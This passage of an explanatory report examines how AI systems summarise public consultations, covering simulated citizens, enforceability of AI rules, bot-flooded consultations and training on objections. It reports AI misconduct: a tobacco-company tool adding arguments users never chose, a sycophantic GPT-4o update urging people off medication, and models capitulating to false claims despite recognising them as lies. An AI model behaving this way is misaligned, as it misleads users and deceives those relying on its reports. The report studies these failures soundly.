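The 19 students rated the tool 6.16 on average, apparently out of 7, for prompting discussion of missing perspectives. Several of the invented people were local business owners worried about costs, and at least two groups then asked the panel about small businesses. One student said that an owner called Tony "can't afford to care about it". Students did not use most of the questions the tool suggested, and found some too general.

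This evidence is encouraging but thin. The study had no comparison group, so ordinary role-play might have worked just as well. Fulay and Roy also didn't ask business owners or university staff whether the characters represented them fairly. One student worried that the tool could stifle diverse voices by being a poor substitute for them. That worry seems reasonable, because another typical character was a member of the university's facilities staff, whom the organisers could have invited.

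Raising a forgotten concern is much easier than predicting what a group thinks. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested how well six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, could predict group opinion. They had GPT-6-sol answer eight policy questions as 640 fictional Koreans, choosing between two positions on each, and compared the answers with national surveys. Across demographic groups, the simulated share choosing a position differed from the survey share by an average of 29 percentage points. In 110 comparisons where the surveys showed one group favouring a position more than another group did, the simulation got the direction right in 49 and reversed it in 51. None of the six models got the direction right in more than half of the comparisons.

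The simulated people were also too alike. On the original survey questions, which ask for a first and second choice, two simulated people of the same sex, age, education and region gave identical answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real people. An official who consulted a simulated refugee camp would probably conclude that refugees agree with each other far more than they do.

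Jang and colleagues then tried to reproduce a 2017 exercise in which South Koreans deliberated about whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. They based 498 simulated people on survey records from the time. In the real panel, support for resuming construction among those who took a side was 57% at the start and 59% at the end. Simulated support started between 29% and 89%, depending on the model, and all six models ended with a majority for stopping. All six gave the real result when asked directly, so missing information doesn't explain the failure.

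The simulated people answered each other's arguments and often changed sides, but in the main experiments they changed sides about as much when they couldn't see what anyone else had written. A lifelike transcript is therefore poor evidence that a simulation reflects real people.

The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and knew only five facts about each person in the reactor exercise, so a different set-up might get better results. Fulay and Roy cite research in which adding much more personal detail improved predictions of individuals' survey answers. But someone has to collect that detail from real people, and could simply ask them for their opinions.

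Jang and colleagues suggest using simulations to raise arguments rather than to measure opinion, although they could not test how well that works. Before the consultation on the bus route, the council could ask a model whom the closure might affect. If the output includes wheelchair users, an officer should contact some of them.

### Who can invoke the rules?

A group may find that a rule about AI exists but none of its members can use it. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agency duty, which officials owe to their own institution, from a right that an affected person can invoke. They read 49 AI governance documents from 19 US states, mostly from North Carolina, and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council.

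North Carolina's policy on responsible AI use says that agencies "shall provide notice" to people whom a system may affect. It also says that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the state. If an agency uses AI on someone's benefits claim without telling her, the agency has broken the policy, but she can't sue the agency under it.

She can still appeal the benefits decision through a county hearing, a state hearing and then a court. But if she doesn't know AI was involved, she has little reason to raise it. Among these documents, the researchers found none in force that gave her a specific right to challenge the AI's part in the decision.

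The table applies their question to several instruments they discuss:

| Instrument | What it provides | Who can invoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's federal AI register | Public information about government AI systems | Anyone can read it, but it gives no way to challenge a system |
| North Carolina's responsible-use policy | Notice, inventories and monitoring | Officials only |
| North Carolina's 2026 AI roadmap | Recommendations, including a way to give feedback | Nobody yet, because it is advisory |
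| Colorado's new AI law | Notice, correction and human review | Consumers can make requests, but only the attorney general can sue |
| North Carolina's 2024 law on private images | Damages and destruction of an AI-made image | The person depicted, in court |

Only the last row lists a way for someone to go to court herself, and it concerns images that private individuals make, not the state's use of AI.

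If Canada's register lists the system that summarised the national AI consultation, people who distrust AI could learn that the system exists, but they couldn't use the register to contest the six sentences that left most of them out. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a study that describes the register as offering visibility without contestability. Canada's rules about challenging automated decisions rest on a government directive that the executive can amend, and a proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025.

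An executive branch can quickly withdraw rights it has granted. In 2024 the US government told federal agencies to notify people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out. The guidance that replaced this in April 2025 dropped both requirements but kept those for human oversight, appeals and public lists of each agency's AI systems. People who read these lists, such as journalists and campaign groups, may therefore be better placed than those a system affects to notice when an agency isn't following its own rules.

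A duty that nobody can enforce may still be useful. A group can ask an agency whether it has met the duty and, if it hasn't, take the broken promise to a legislator or a reporter. Officials can also comply without a court order, and presumably often do. Gaikwad and colleagues worry that lists and roadmaps could make the public and legislators think AI is under control before anyone has a right to challenge it. They haven't shown that this happens, but North Carolina offers an early test. Its roadmap promises a way for the public to give feedback by December 2026, and the researchers suggest checking whether it states who receives a complaint and what that office has the power to do.

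## Who may object for a community, and what if objections are cheap to fake?

An office that takes complaints about AI has to decide whose complaints count. Who complains hardly matters for a claim like "the summary leaves out every reply that came by post", because the council can check its own records. It matters much more for a claim like "wheelchair users would rather have a door-to-door service than ramps", because only some people can credibly say that on the group's behalf, and AI has made it easy to invent people who say it.

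### Who can speak for a group?

The simplest rule lets any member object, so no leader can block a complaint and nobody has to wait for a committee. But members with time, money and confidence tend to object most, which may be partly why US flood maps changed more often where homes were expensive. For example, if the few wheelchair users who write to the council all own cars, they may ask for parking bays, and the council may think it has met disabled passengers' needs.

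An elected or traditional body can agree on a position for the whole community and sign an agreement. But its leaders can put their own interests first, for example by approving a map that gives their relatives the best land. Even honest leaders influence whom outsiders hear. Near Pù Mát National Park, village heads recruited the people who checked the researchers' findings. An institution that sets up such a body can also close it, as Amsterdam did with its Participatieraad.

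Advocacy organisations have lawyers and experts, and they can complain for people who are afraid to give their names. But the people they speak for usually didn't choose them and can't vote them out. An organisation may prefer cases that suit its campaign or its funders. Disabled people have long criticised charities that parents and professionals run on their behalf.

A randomly chosen panel is harder to capture because nobody can volunteer for it, but it can easily miss a small group. If the council drew 12 of its 400 respondents at random, the panel would have a 28% chance of including none of the 40 wheelchair users. Most people also decline such invitations, so the panel is made up of those who had the time and felt safe enough to come.

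All four arrangements tend to hide disagreement within the group, since officials want one answer and spokespeople look stronger if they give one. The council could ask anyone who speaks for a group how they consulted it and what the dissenters said, and let the dissenters object too.

### The CARE principles

Indigenous peoples have worked out in some detail why a group, and not only its members, should control data about the group. Indigenous researchers and their allies drafted the CARE principles at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018, according to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*. They wanted to complement the open data movement's FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The FAIR principles make data easier to share but don't specify who should benefit from it or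 make decisions about it.

Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, explain the four principles:

- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous nations and communities should be able to use the data themselves, for instance to evaluate services.
- **Authority to control:** Indigenous peoples set the rules for data about them and take part in decisions about data that others hold.
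- **Responsibility:** whoever works with the data should build respectful relationships and invest in the community's own skills.
- **Ethics:** Indigenous peoples themselves assess the benefits, harms and possible future uses.

The principles cover data that governments produce about Indigenous peoples as collectives. They would therefore cover an AI summary containing the line "residents of the reserve broadly support the mine," even though the summary is nobody's personal data.

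They also make clear who has standing. Carroll and colleagues distinguish Indigenous peoples and nations, which hold the rights, from groups such as health organisations, non-profits and businesses, which have no inherent sovereignty. A ministry that consults an Indigenous health charity has therefore not consulted the nation. The nation's authority comes from the right to self-determination, which the United Nations affirmed in its 2007 declaration on Indigenous rights. Carroll and colleagues suggest that other minorities could build on the principles, but the 40 wheelchair users have no government or membership rules, so they could adopt the demand for collective benefit more easily than the claim to authority.

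Self-determination means that each people decides how it governs itself and who belongs to it. But this offers little help to a member whose leaders have approved a misleading summary. She still needs a way to object as an individual, at least to factual errors.

The principles are not law, and non-Indigenous governments hold most of the data. In the paper's comparison, the Open Data Charter's principles, which governments use, directly address only one of the four, collective benefit. That is probably the easiest to promise, because a government can share benefits without giving up control. The paper calls for more research into mechanisms for putting the four principles into practice.

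### The responses that Britain's health department excluded

In late 2023 the UK government consulted the public on smoking and youth vaping. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that the health department excluded 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as the work of bots. These responses didn't follow the path a person filling in the form would take. Many were duplicates, sent in quick succession from a small number of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections.

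Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore examined the episode in the journal Tobacco Control. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) report their figures. All but two of the excluded responses answered only three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Including the bots would have made 81.3% of respondents appear to oppose the restrictions, which 79.6% of the remaining respondents supported.

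Maani and Gilmore could not verify the department's sorting. The department refused their request for all the responses, citing the cost, and withheld metadata under Freedom of Information Act exemptions. It eventually gave them a summary table and a file of the answers. Maani and Gilmore also couldn't tell who sent the responses or with what technology. The Guardian attributed the responses to AI bots, but the study doesn't, and a simple script could have ticked the same three boxes.

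The department was very probably right about nearly all of the excluded responses, since 90,000 real people would not have answered so uniformly. But suppose a man in a hostel saw a post about the consultation, used a shared computer, ticked three boxes and left. His response would look much like the fakes. He couldn't tell from a published total whether it included his response, and if he gave no name, he would struggle to prove which response was his. He could ask a court to review the exclusion, normally within three months, but this would be almost useless in practice, since one more opponent of the restrictions would not have changed the result. On the published figures, roughly 16,500 of the excluded responses would have to be genuine before supporters of the restrictions lost their majority.

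A simple remedy would be to give everyone a receipt number, publish the receipt numbers of excluded responses and allow a few weeks for people to ask an official to look again. This wouldn't reveal how the department detects bots. The department was more open about respondents with links to the tobacco industry. It asked everyone to declare such links, and 307 did. It summarised their views separately and said that it had not considered them when setting policy, so these respondents could at least see what had happened to their answers.

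Real people who submit a company's text are harder to classify. The EU's 2026 consultation on tobacco law drew 88,000 contributions. Dutch broadcasters analysed more than 65,000 of them and concluded that AI had written 35%, almost all through a tool from Philip Morris International, according to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026). The tool offered users eleven aspects they might consider important, and only one favoured stricter rules. In at least 50 cases it added arguments that the user hadn't chosen. The users in those cases are also represented people, because an AI system misreported their opinions under their own names.

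This account comes from anti-smoking campaigners, and similar wording doesn't prove that anyone faked anything. An opinion piece in The Critic about a consultation on nicotine taxes argues that the suspicious "talking points" were fairly obvious things for ordinary people to write.

### Do AI-written complaints help people or swamp reviewers?

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) passes complaints to banks, credit agencies and other financial companies, which must reply. Its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) shows how fast they have multiplied:

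| Year | Complaints |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

The report links the growth to language models and AI agents, which let "bad actors" flood the system with duplicate and spurious complaints. AI can't explain all of the growth, because complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In a later statement, the CFPB also lists firms that promise to repair people's credit and influencers who urge followers to complain.

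*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) examined 687,241 complaints to the CFPB. The share that AI had written or substantially changed reached 15.3% in August 2023 and levelled off at 17.7% over the following year, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Total complaints almost doubled between 2023 and 2024 while that share barely moved, so AI writing was probably not the main cause of that growth. These estimates are cautious, and AI agents may account for more of the increase in 2025.

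Many of the extra complaints probably had merit. The three big credit agencies closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 by giving people something other than money, typically a corrected credit report, up from 1.3 million in 2024. These counts are imperfect because one person can complain to all three agencies, the agencies defined this outcome differently, and they may sometimes delete an accurate entry because that costs less than investigating it. Even so, these problems are unlikely to explain the whole increase of 800,000.

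AI could help most where officials reject complaints for errors of form. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025), which proposes a chatbot to help people with complaints in India, reports that these often fail because people choose the wrong jurisdiction or miss a legal requirement. *The New Pro Se* (2026) studied complaints by people who represent themselves in US federal courts. Among those written without a standard form, the median density of legal citations was 37% higher in complaints that a detector flagged as AI-written than in the rest. A complaint that looks better may not be stronger, though, and a judge still has to check whether the citations support the claim.

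The evidence of fraud is weaker than the CFPB's language suggests. In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints as suspected fraud, or 8% of those the CFPB sent them. One credit agency made more than 90% of these returns. The three credit agencies receive similar kinds of complaints, so the returns probably reflect that agency's policy more than a pattern among complainants.

Reviewers are still under strain. By mid-2025 all three agencies were taking more than 50 days on average to reply, close to the 60-day limit, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025). The agencies also send many people nearly identical replies, and have sent some of these replies more than 1,000 times.

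British councils face the same trade-off. The Guardian reported in November 2025 on Objector, a £45 service that uses AI to find grounds for opposing a planning application and writes the objection. Its founders want to help people who can't afford a planning lawyer. Each letter may raise a valid point, but planning officers have to read them all.

### What filters cost people who are afraid

An institution can limit fake objections in several ways, which differ in what they ask of people who can't safely give their names:

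| Filter | Effect on fakes | Cost to anonymous or frightened people |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Stop most bots, but not real people who sign a company's text | High, because they must identify themselves or stay silent |
| Reading a random sample | Caps the reviewers' work, but fakes fill the sample too | Low, though a rare objection will probably go unread |
| Grouping similar objections | Makes a thousand copies little more work than one | Low, unless the institution rejects the whole group |
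| A random panel | Keeps fakes out if the list of names is reliable | High, because members must take part in person, and people without a settled address may not be on the list |

The CFPB chose identity checks. According to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*, the three credit agencies influenced changes in February 2026 that require complainants to attest that their complaint is true and to give enough personal information to be identifiable. In June the CFPB announced that anyone creating an online account must also verify an email address and a mobile number. The National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* objects that the CFPB gave no evidence of widespread abuse and no test for distinguishing abuse from a legitimate complaint. Some identification is reasonable, because a credit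 agency needs to know whose file to correct. But the added email and phone check will exclude some people with real complaints, such as a woman whose violent partner monitors her phone.

Trade groups have also suggested monitoring or restricting complaints from the same IP address, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*. Restrictions could block people who share a connection in a library or a refuge.

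The CFPB now tells people to dispute an error with the credit agency before they complain, and is considering letting agencies send back complaints from people who haven't. About 90% of complainants say they disputed the error first. Experian's records support nearly all of these claims, but in 2024 and early 2025 Equifax confirmed only about 37% and TransUnion about 30%. Under such a rule, a company could send back a complaint about itself because its own records show no earlier dispute.

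Grouping looks like the best of the four filters for written objections, provided that somebody reads each group. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) notes that some credit agencies' software rejects batches of complaints that share phrases, which can block complaints from people who separately asked ChatGPT for help. AI detectors are no better, since they sometimes mistake non-native speakers' writing for a machine's. Grouping can also fail, because AI can reword a single complaint a thousand ways or invent a thousand different ones.

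When an institution needs to know that an objector is real, it can have a third party check. An advice centre could confirm that a tenant lives in the building and pass on her objection under a number, so her landlord and the council never learn her name. This costs money, and she has to trust the centre to keep its records safe.

### One good objection can outweigh a thousand

Fake responses do the most damage when the question is how many people share a view. If 400 bots joined the council's 400 real respondents, the threshold for justified representation in a ten-point summary would double from 40 people to 80. The wheelchair users would lose their claim to a point on ramps, even though none of their comments had been deleted.

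The number of people who object is a poor guide to whether a synthesis contains an error. Australia's "robodebt" scheme claimed that welfare recipients owed money, based on averaging their yearly income across fortnights, much as Michigan's MiDAS averaged quarterly earnings. In *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the government conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt had no proper basis. Six months later it promised to refund about 470,000 debts. A class action was also under way by then, so her case wasn't the only pressure, but all of those debts had the same flaw as hers. An earlier challenger never got a ruling because the government cancelled her debt first, which shows how an institution can quietly settle a strong objection without correcting the error behind it.

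A random sample would probably miss an objection like this. If reviewers read 200 of 10,000 objections, a point that only one person makes has a 2% chance of being read. They would do better to sort the objections into distinct claims, then estimate how many people each claim would affect if true and how long it would take to check.

Suppose the council gets 1,000 messages saying that its bus summary is "biased" and one saying that the AI system never received the replies that came by post. The 1,000 messages give the council nothing specific to check. The single message may concern dozens of people, and an officer can test it in ten minutes by comparing the letters on file with the list of replies the system processed. The result will be the same whether the sender is a wheelchair user, a lobbyist or a bot, so the council has no reason to ask for a name.

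This approach still favours people who know what evidence to look for, and AI can fabricate a photograph as easily as a letter. The council can reduce both problems by publishing how many replies it received and processed through each channel, and by checking claims against its own records before it asks the objector for proof. In the vaping consultation, the department excluded only responses that consisted entirely of ticked boxes, so it removed no written arguments, though it may have excluded a few real opponents.

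## Do people's objections improve the feedback used to align AI?

When the council upholds the objection about ramps, it fixes one summary. The developer of its AI system could also train a model on the old and new versions, which might make it less likely to leave ramps out of another town's summary. But no published study appears to have trained a model on summaries contested by the people they represent and then measured the result. The closest evidence is about staff who correct AI notes, people who rate summaries, and users who challenge a model's answers.

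### How an objection becomes a training example

The usual method would take four steps:

1. The council gives the developer the 400 replies, the original eight-point summary and the corrected version with a ninth point about ramps.
2. The developer stores the two summaries as a preference pair, with a label showing that the corrected one is better.
3. Using many such pairs, the developer trains a reward model, which gives any summary a score, to score corrected versions higher.
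4. The developer trains the summarising model to write summaries that the reward model scores highly.

In step 3, training adjusts the reward model to reduce a number called the loss. The standard loss is:

L(θ) = −E[log σ(r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻))]

The source material (the 400 replies) is x, the corrected summary is y⁺ and the original is y⁻. The reward model's score for a summary is r_θ, where θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the corrected summary is better. The logarithm is natural, and E is the average over all pairs. If both summaries get the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the corrected one scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

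Developers already train models on preferences about summaries, but those preferences rarely come from the people the summaries describe. A dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released in 2020 has more than 90,000 training comparisons, according to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026). Trained labellers picked the better of two summaries, nearly always of a Reddit post. *Leveraging Generative Models for Real-Time Query-Driven Text Summarization in Large-Scale Web Search* (2025) describes a search engine that learned from users' clicks instead.

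An objection contains much more information than a click or a thumbs-down:

| | Thumbs-down | Upheld objection |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fault is | Somewhere in the summary | None of the eight points mentions ramps |
| Why it matters | Unknown | Wheelchair users can't board at the replacement stops |
| How to check it | No way to | Read the 40 replies about ramps |
| What would be better | Unknown | The nine-point version |

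The standard loss uses only the last row. It compares two texts and leaves out the reason and the source. From one pair, a reward model can't distinguish whether the corrected summary was preferred because it covers disabled passengers or because it is longer. Corrections of omissions nearly always add words, so a reward model trained mainly on them could learn to give long summaries higher scores.

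The developer can use the rest of the objection to avoid this, for instance by making a second pair in which the sentence about ramps replaces a redundant one and the length stays the same. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) reports that pairs of very similar summaries help a model focus on subtle differences. The developer should also include objections that the council rejected, with the original summary marked as better, so that the reward model isn't trained only on successful objections.

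### Airbnb staff corrected the notes

The nearest real example is a system at Airbnb that writes notes while support staff deal with customers. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, describe two uses for staff corrections. Each corrected note becomes part of the model's input for the next one, so the correction lasts for the rest of that case. Airbnb also saves the notes from before and after each edit to retrain the model.

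Some edits only reflect personal taste, so Airbnb doesn't train on all of them. A language model checks every edited note, and people check a sample. A stronger model rewrites the notes that fail. Airbnb then compares the before and after versions and keeps only the pairs with a clear improvement.

The researchers tested the retrained model, a version of Mixtral-8x7B, on 1,200 conversations. Its overall score, which averages completeness, truthfulness and conciseness, rose from 0.879 to 0.885. This gain is statistically significant but small. Earlier training on Airbnb's own examples had raised the score more, from 0.787 to 0.879. Most of the new gain was in completeness, which rose from 0.824 to 0.842. That is mildly encouraging, because omissions are the hardest fault for the people represented to contest.

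But staff made the corrections, and nobody asked customers whether the notes described them fairly. A support worker will add a promised refund that the notes left out, because a colleague may need to know about it, but she is less likely to notice that the notes make the customer sound unreasonable. GPT-4o scored the notes against Airbnb's own definition of completeness, which covers the customer's problem and what staff promised or did about it.

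A developer could fill this gap by training copies of one model, each on a different kind of feedback, such as thumbs-up clicks, staff edits or upheld objections from the people represented. People in new consultations would then judge how well each copy summarised their own replies.

### What DeliberationJudge learned from ratings

People's judgements of summaries seem to contain information that general-purpose models lack. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* trained a small scoring model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the ratings people gave to summaries. Its scores correlated moderately with human judgements, at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next-best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

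Showing GPT-5, a general model, five examples closed part of the gap with DeliberationJudge. GPT-5 reached 0.37 for how well a summary represented someone's view, compared with DeliberationJudge's 0.47, but only 0.21 for neutrality, compared with 0.49. Newer models may do better.

The bigger problem is that DeliberationJudge did poorly on two new questions, about banning phones in schools and about flexible work. Its correlations with people's ratings fell to between 0.05 and 0.23, depending on what they were rating. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, did even worse after being trained on the same ratings as DeliberationJudge. A reward model trained on objections to housing summaries could therefore be nearly useless for summaries about a bus route, so a developer would need objections on many subjects.

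Ratings are also weaker evidence than upheld objections, because the raters hadn't written any of the opinions in the summaries and nobody checked whether a low rating was deserved. The researchers suggest adapting DeliberationJudge into a reward model, but only as future work.

### When users' clicks made GPT-4o worse

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It began withdrawing the update within days because the updated model was too sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them at the expense of the truth. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

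*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI adds that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, so it is unclear how much user feedback contributed.

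Before the launch, users' clicks in a small trial made OpenAI's new model look good, while some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision. Users' written complaints then showed what was wrong with the model. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes posts reporting that it had encouraged people to stop taking their medication and had endorsed conspiracy theories.

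This supports using objections rather than clicks, but the complaints about GPT-4o had an unusual advantage because, as Dai and colleagues point out, the fault affected all kinds of users and made for funny or shocking posts. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe delusions that seemed to come from long conversations with ChatGPT, but these reports led to no comparable response. A complaint about a missing sentence on ramps is even less likely to spread widely.

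User ratings are an even worse guide for syntheses, because the person giving the rating is usually an official. A caseworker may give a thumbs-up to a short, clear summary of an asylum interview without knowing that it leaves out a death threat, and the claimant has no way to rate it. Enríquez and colleagues warn that even when participants can rate a summary themselves, they may prefer one that validates their views to one that challenges them.

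### Does a model give in when the objection is wrong?

An institution that receives thousands of objections may let the AI system rule on them. This requires a model that accepts good objections and resists bad ones, which many models don't do reliably. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an early test in which just asking "are you sure?" made ten models change 46% of their answers on average.

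*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models with more persistent users. A language model played someone who was sure of something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, and argued for up to 25 turns. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the false claim. The figures include the 2% to 8% of cases in which the model didn't give the right answer at the start.

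| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |

The models often agreed even when they seemed able to identify the error. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek's written reasoning described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, but its reply agreed without the correction. Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with models weakening their answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) also found that models agreed more when challenged aggressively. An AI reviewer with these tendencies would favour people who complain forcefully over people who are frightened or polite.

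Models are sometimes right to change an answer when challenged. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, challenged models on arithmetic problems with known answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation and usually reached the right answer. When a user stated the opposite answer as an opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, mostly without showing any new work. Counting every changed answer as a fault would miss this difference.

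Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a rule for when challenges help. Let a be the share of answers that were right at first, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects when challenged, and k the share of right answers that it abandons. Accuracy then changes by:

(1 − a)c − ak

Challenging a model's answers raises its accuracy only if a, the share it got right at first, is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. When Lee let the small model Qwen3-4B write long replies, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, which puts the limit at 76%. It had started with 66% right, so challenges raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. When Lee cut the replies short, the model corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and the gain disappeared.

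Other small models do far worse. When challenged, one in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) corrected 12.5% of its wrong answers and abandoned 41.8% of its right ones. By Lee's rule, challenging this model raises its accuracy only if fewer than 23% of its answers were right at first.

People challenge the sentences they believe are wrong, so a is lower among contested sentences than in the whole summary. If they challenged sentences at random, a model like that would do great harm, because most sentences in a decent summary are right. A resident can also point to her reply, whereas the users in these tests had no evidence or were mistaken. A council could make better use of an AI reviewer by having it look up the replies and write out its reasoning before it answers, and by leaving the decision to a person.

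### What wrong rulings do to the training data

Human reviewers will also uphold some bad objections and reject some good ones. Suppose that careful judges would prefer the corrected summary to the original with probability p, but the reviewer records the wrong preference at rate e. The recorded preference is then:

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e

The first term covers cases where the corrected version is better and the reviewer gets it right. The second covers cases where the original is better and the reviewer wrongly upholds the objection. If p is 0.9, mistakes have this effect:

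| Error rate e | Recorded preference | Score gap the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

The last column shows the gap between the two scores that gives the recorded probability in the loss function. Random mistakes weaken what the model learns but don't reverse it unless reviewers are wrong more than half the time. With enough pairs, a developer can still tell which version is better.

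Mistakes are more dangerous when they all favour the same side. Suppose the correction is really better in 60% of disputes. A reviewer who upholds every good objection, but also upholds 30% of bad ones to avoid arguments, will record the correction as better in 72%. The reward model would then learn that objectors are right more often than they are, which could push the summariser towards the kind of sycophancy that made OpenAI withdraw a model update. An AI reviewer that gives in under pressure would make the same mistake.

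Developers can filter out labels that contradict each other. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* found that this improved training, but its labels came from automatic measures of accuracy. In a consultation, labels may conflict because residents disagree, so filtering them could remove the minority's objections.

### Some groups report more of the errors they meet

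Even if reviewers never made a mistake, the objections would still come from the people most willing to object. This distortion, called reporting bias, arises when some people who encounter an error are more likely to report it than others.

Suppose an AI tool summarises interviews with 1,000 fluent English speakers and 1,000 people who needed an interpreter, and makes 100 errors in each group. The fluent speakers report 50 of their errors and the others report 5, so the developer may conclude that the tool is ten times worse for fluent speakers. If the developer trains the model on these complaints, 91% of the examples will come from fluent speakers. The model may then get better at the problems they reported but no better at others, such as dates that an interpreter garbled.

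A random audit corrects this. The developer, or preferably someone independent, checks 200 randomly chosen summaries from each group against the recordings. The audit should find about 20 errors in each set of 200, which suggests 100 errors per 1,000 people in both groups. Allowing for chance, the true number in each group would probably be between about 70 and 150, which would rule out a tenfold difference.

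The audit also shows how often each group reports errors. The developer could use this to count each fluent speaker's complaint twice and each complaint from the other group 20 times, bringing both groups' totals to 100. But five people's complaints would then represent 100 errors, and one mistaken complaint would count as 20. Training on the errors the audit found, about 20 from each group, would be safer, and the complaints could show auditors what kinds of error to look for. Auditors may need that help because a claimant can notice a misleading phrase that seems fine to a stranger.

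### Pooling reports to find a group that a system harms

Complaints can also reveal a pattern that no single complainant could see. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test that flags a group if its share of all complaints is more than β times its share of everyone the system affects. The test runs again whenever a complaint arrives. Its thresholds limit the overall chance of wrongly flagging any group, however many groups and complaints there are. The researchers set this limit at 10%.

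The researchers tried the test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after covid vaccination in the US. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, set β to 2, and fed in the reports in the order they arrived. One version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, in late March 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were at higher risk. The result is promising, although the researchers knew in advance which side effect to look for.

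They also used real mortgage decisions made by three large US lenders in 2019, but had to simulate the complaints. With β at 1.2, the same version needed an average of between 403 and 638 complaints to flag a group, depending on who was more likely to complain. On average, people in the first group it flagged were about 1.7 times as likely as applicants in general to be refused a loan despite healthy finances.

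The test measures who complains, so inferring harm from its result requires an assumption about how readily each group reports errors. Let b be the number of complaints a group makes per error, divided by the average for everyone. A group that the test flags at β has an error rate at least β/b times the average. For example, if β is 1.75 and b is at most 1.25, the group's error rate is at least 1.4 times the average.

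In the interview example, the fluent speakers are half of the people but make 91% of the complaints, a ratio of 1.82. If complaints kept arriving in these proportions, the test would eventually flag the fluent speakers at 1.75. A developer who assumed that b was at most 1.25 would then conclude that fluent speakers suffer at least 40% more errors than average, even though both groups suffer the same number. The true value of b is 1.82, which the developer could estimate from the audit.

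In the June 2026 version of their paper on aggregated reporting, Dai and colleagues write that, as far as they know, no public system of this kind is in mainstream use for AI. They suggest that whoever runs one could verify some of the reports to learn about reporting behaviour. For a synthesis, the institution would also have to publish how many people in each group the AI system had described, since the test can't work without that figure.

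### Would people object differently if it trained the model?

Some people might object less if their objections were used to train AI. A claimant who wants to correct her summary may not want a technology company to train on her account of torture. Others want an institution to stop using a system, as Amsterdam's advisory council did with Smart Check, and have little reason to help improve it for free.

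Others might object more strategically, because an objection used to train a model can affect every later summary. A landlords' association might ignore one sentence about damp in one town's housing report, but contest every such sentence in 50 towns if this trained the model to understate damp problems. The people objecting could all be real, unlike the bots in the vaping consultation.

Honest groups would have a reason to exaggerate too. Suppose a developer decides how much space to give disability concerns by averaging what two groups ask for. One wants 20 words and the other wants none, so the average is 10. The first group can get its 20 words by asking for 40. Taking the median of many groups' requests would make exaggeration less useful, because a group that wants more than the median can't raise it by asking for even more. But a median gives a small group with unusual needs almost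 no influence.

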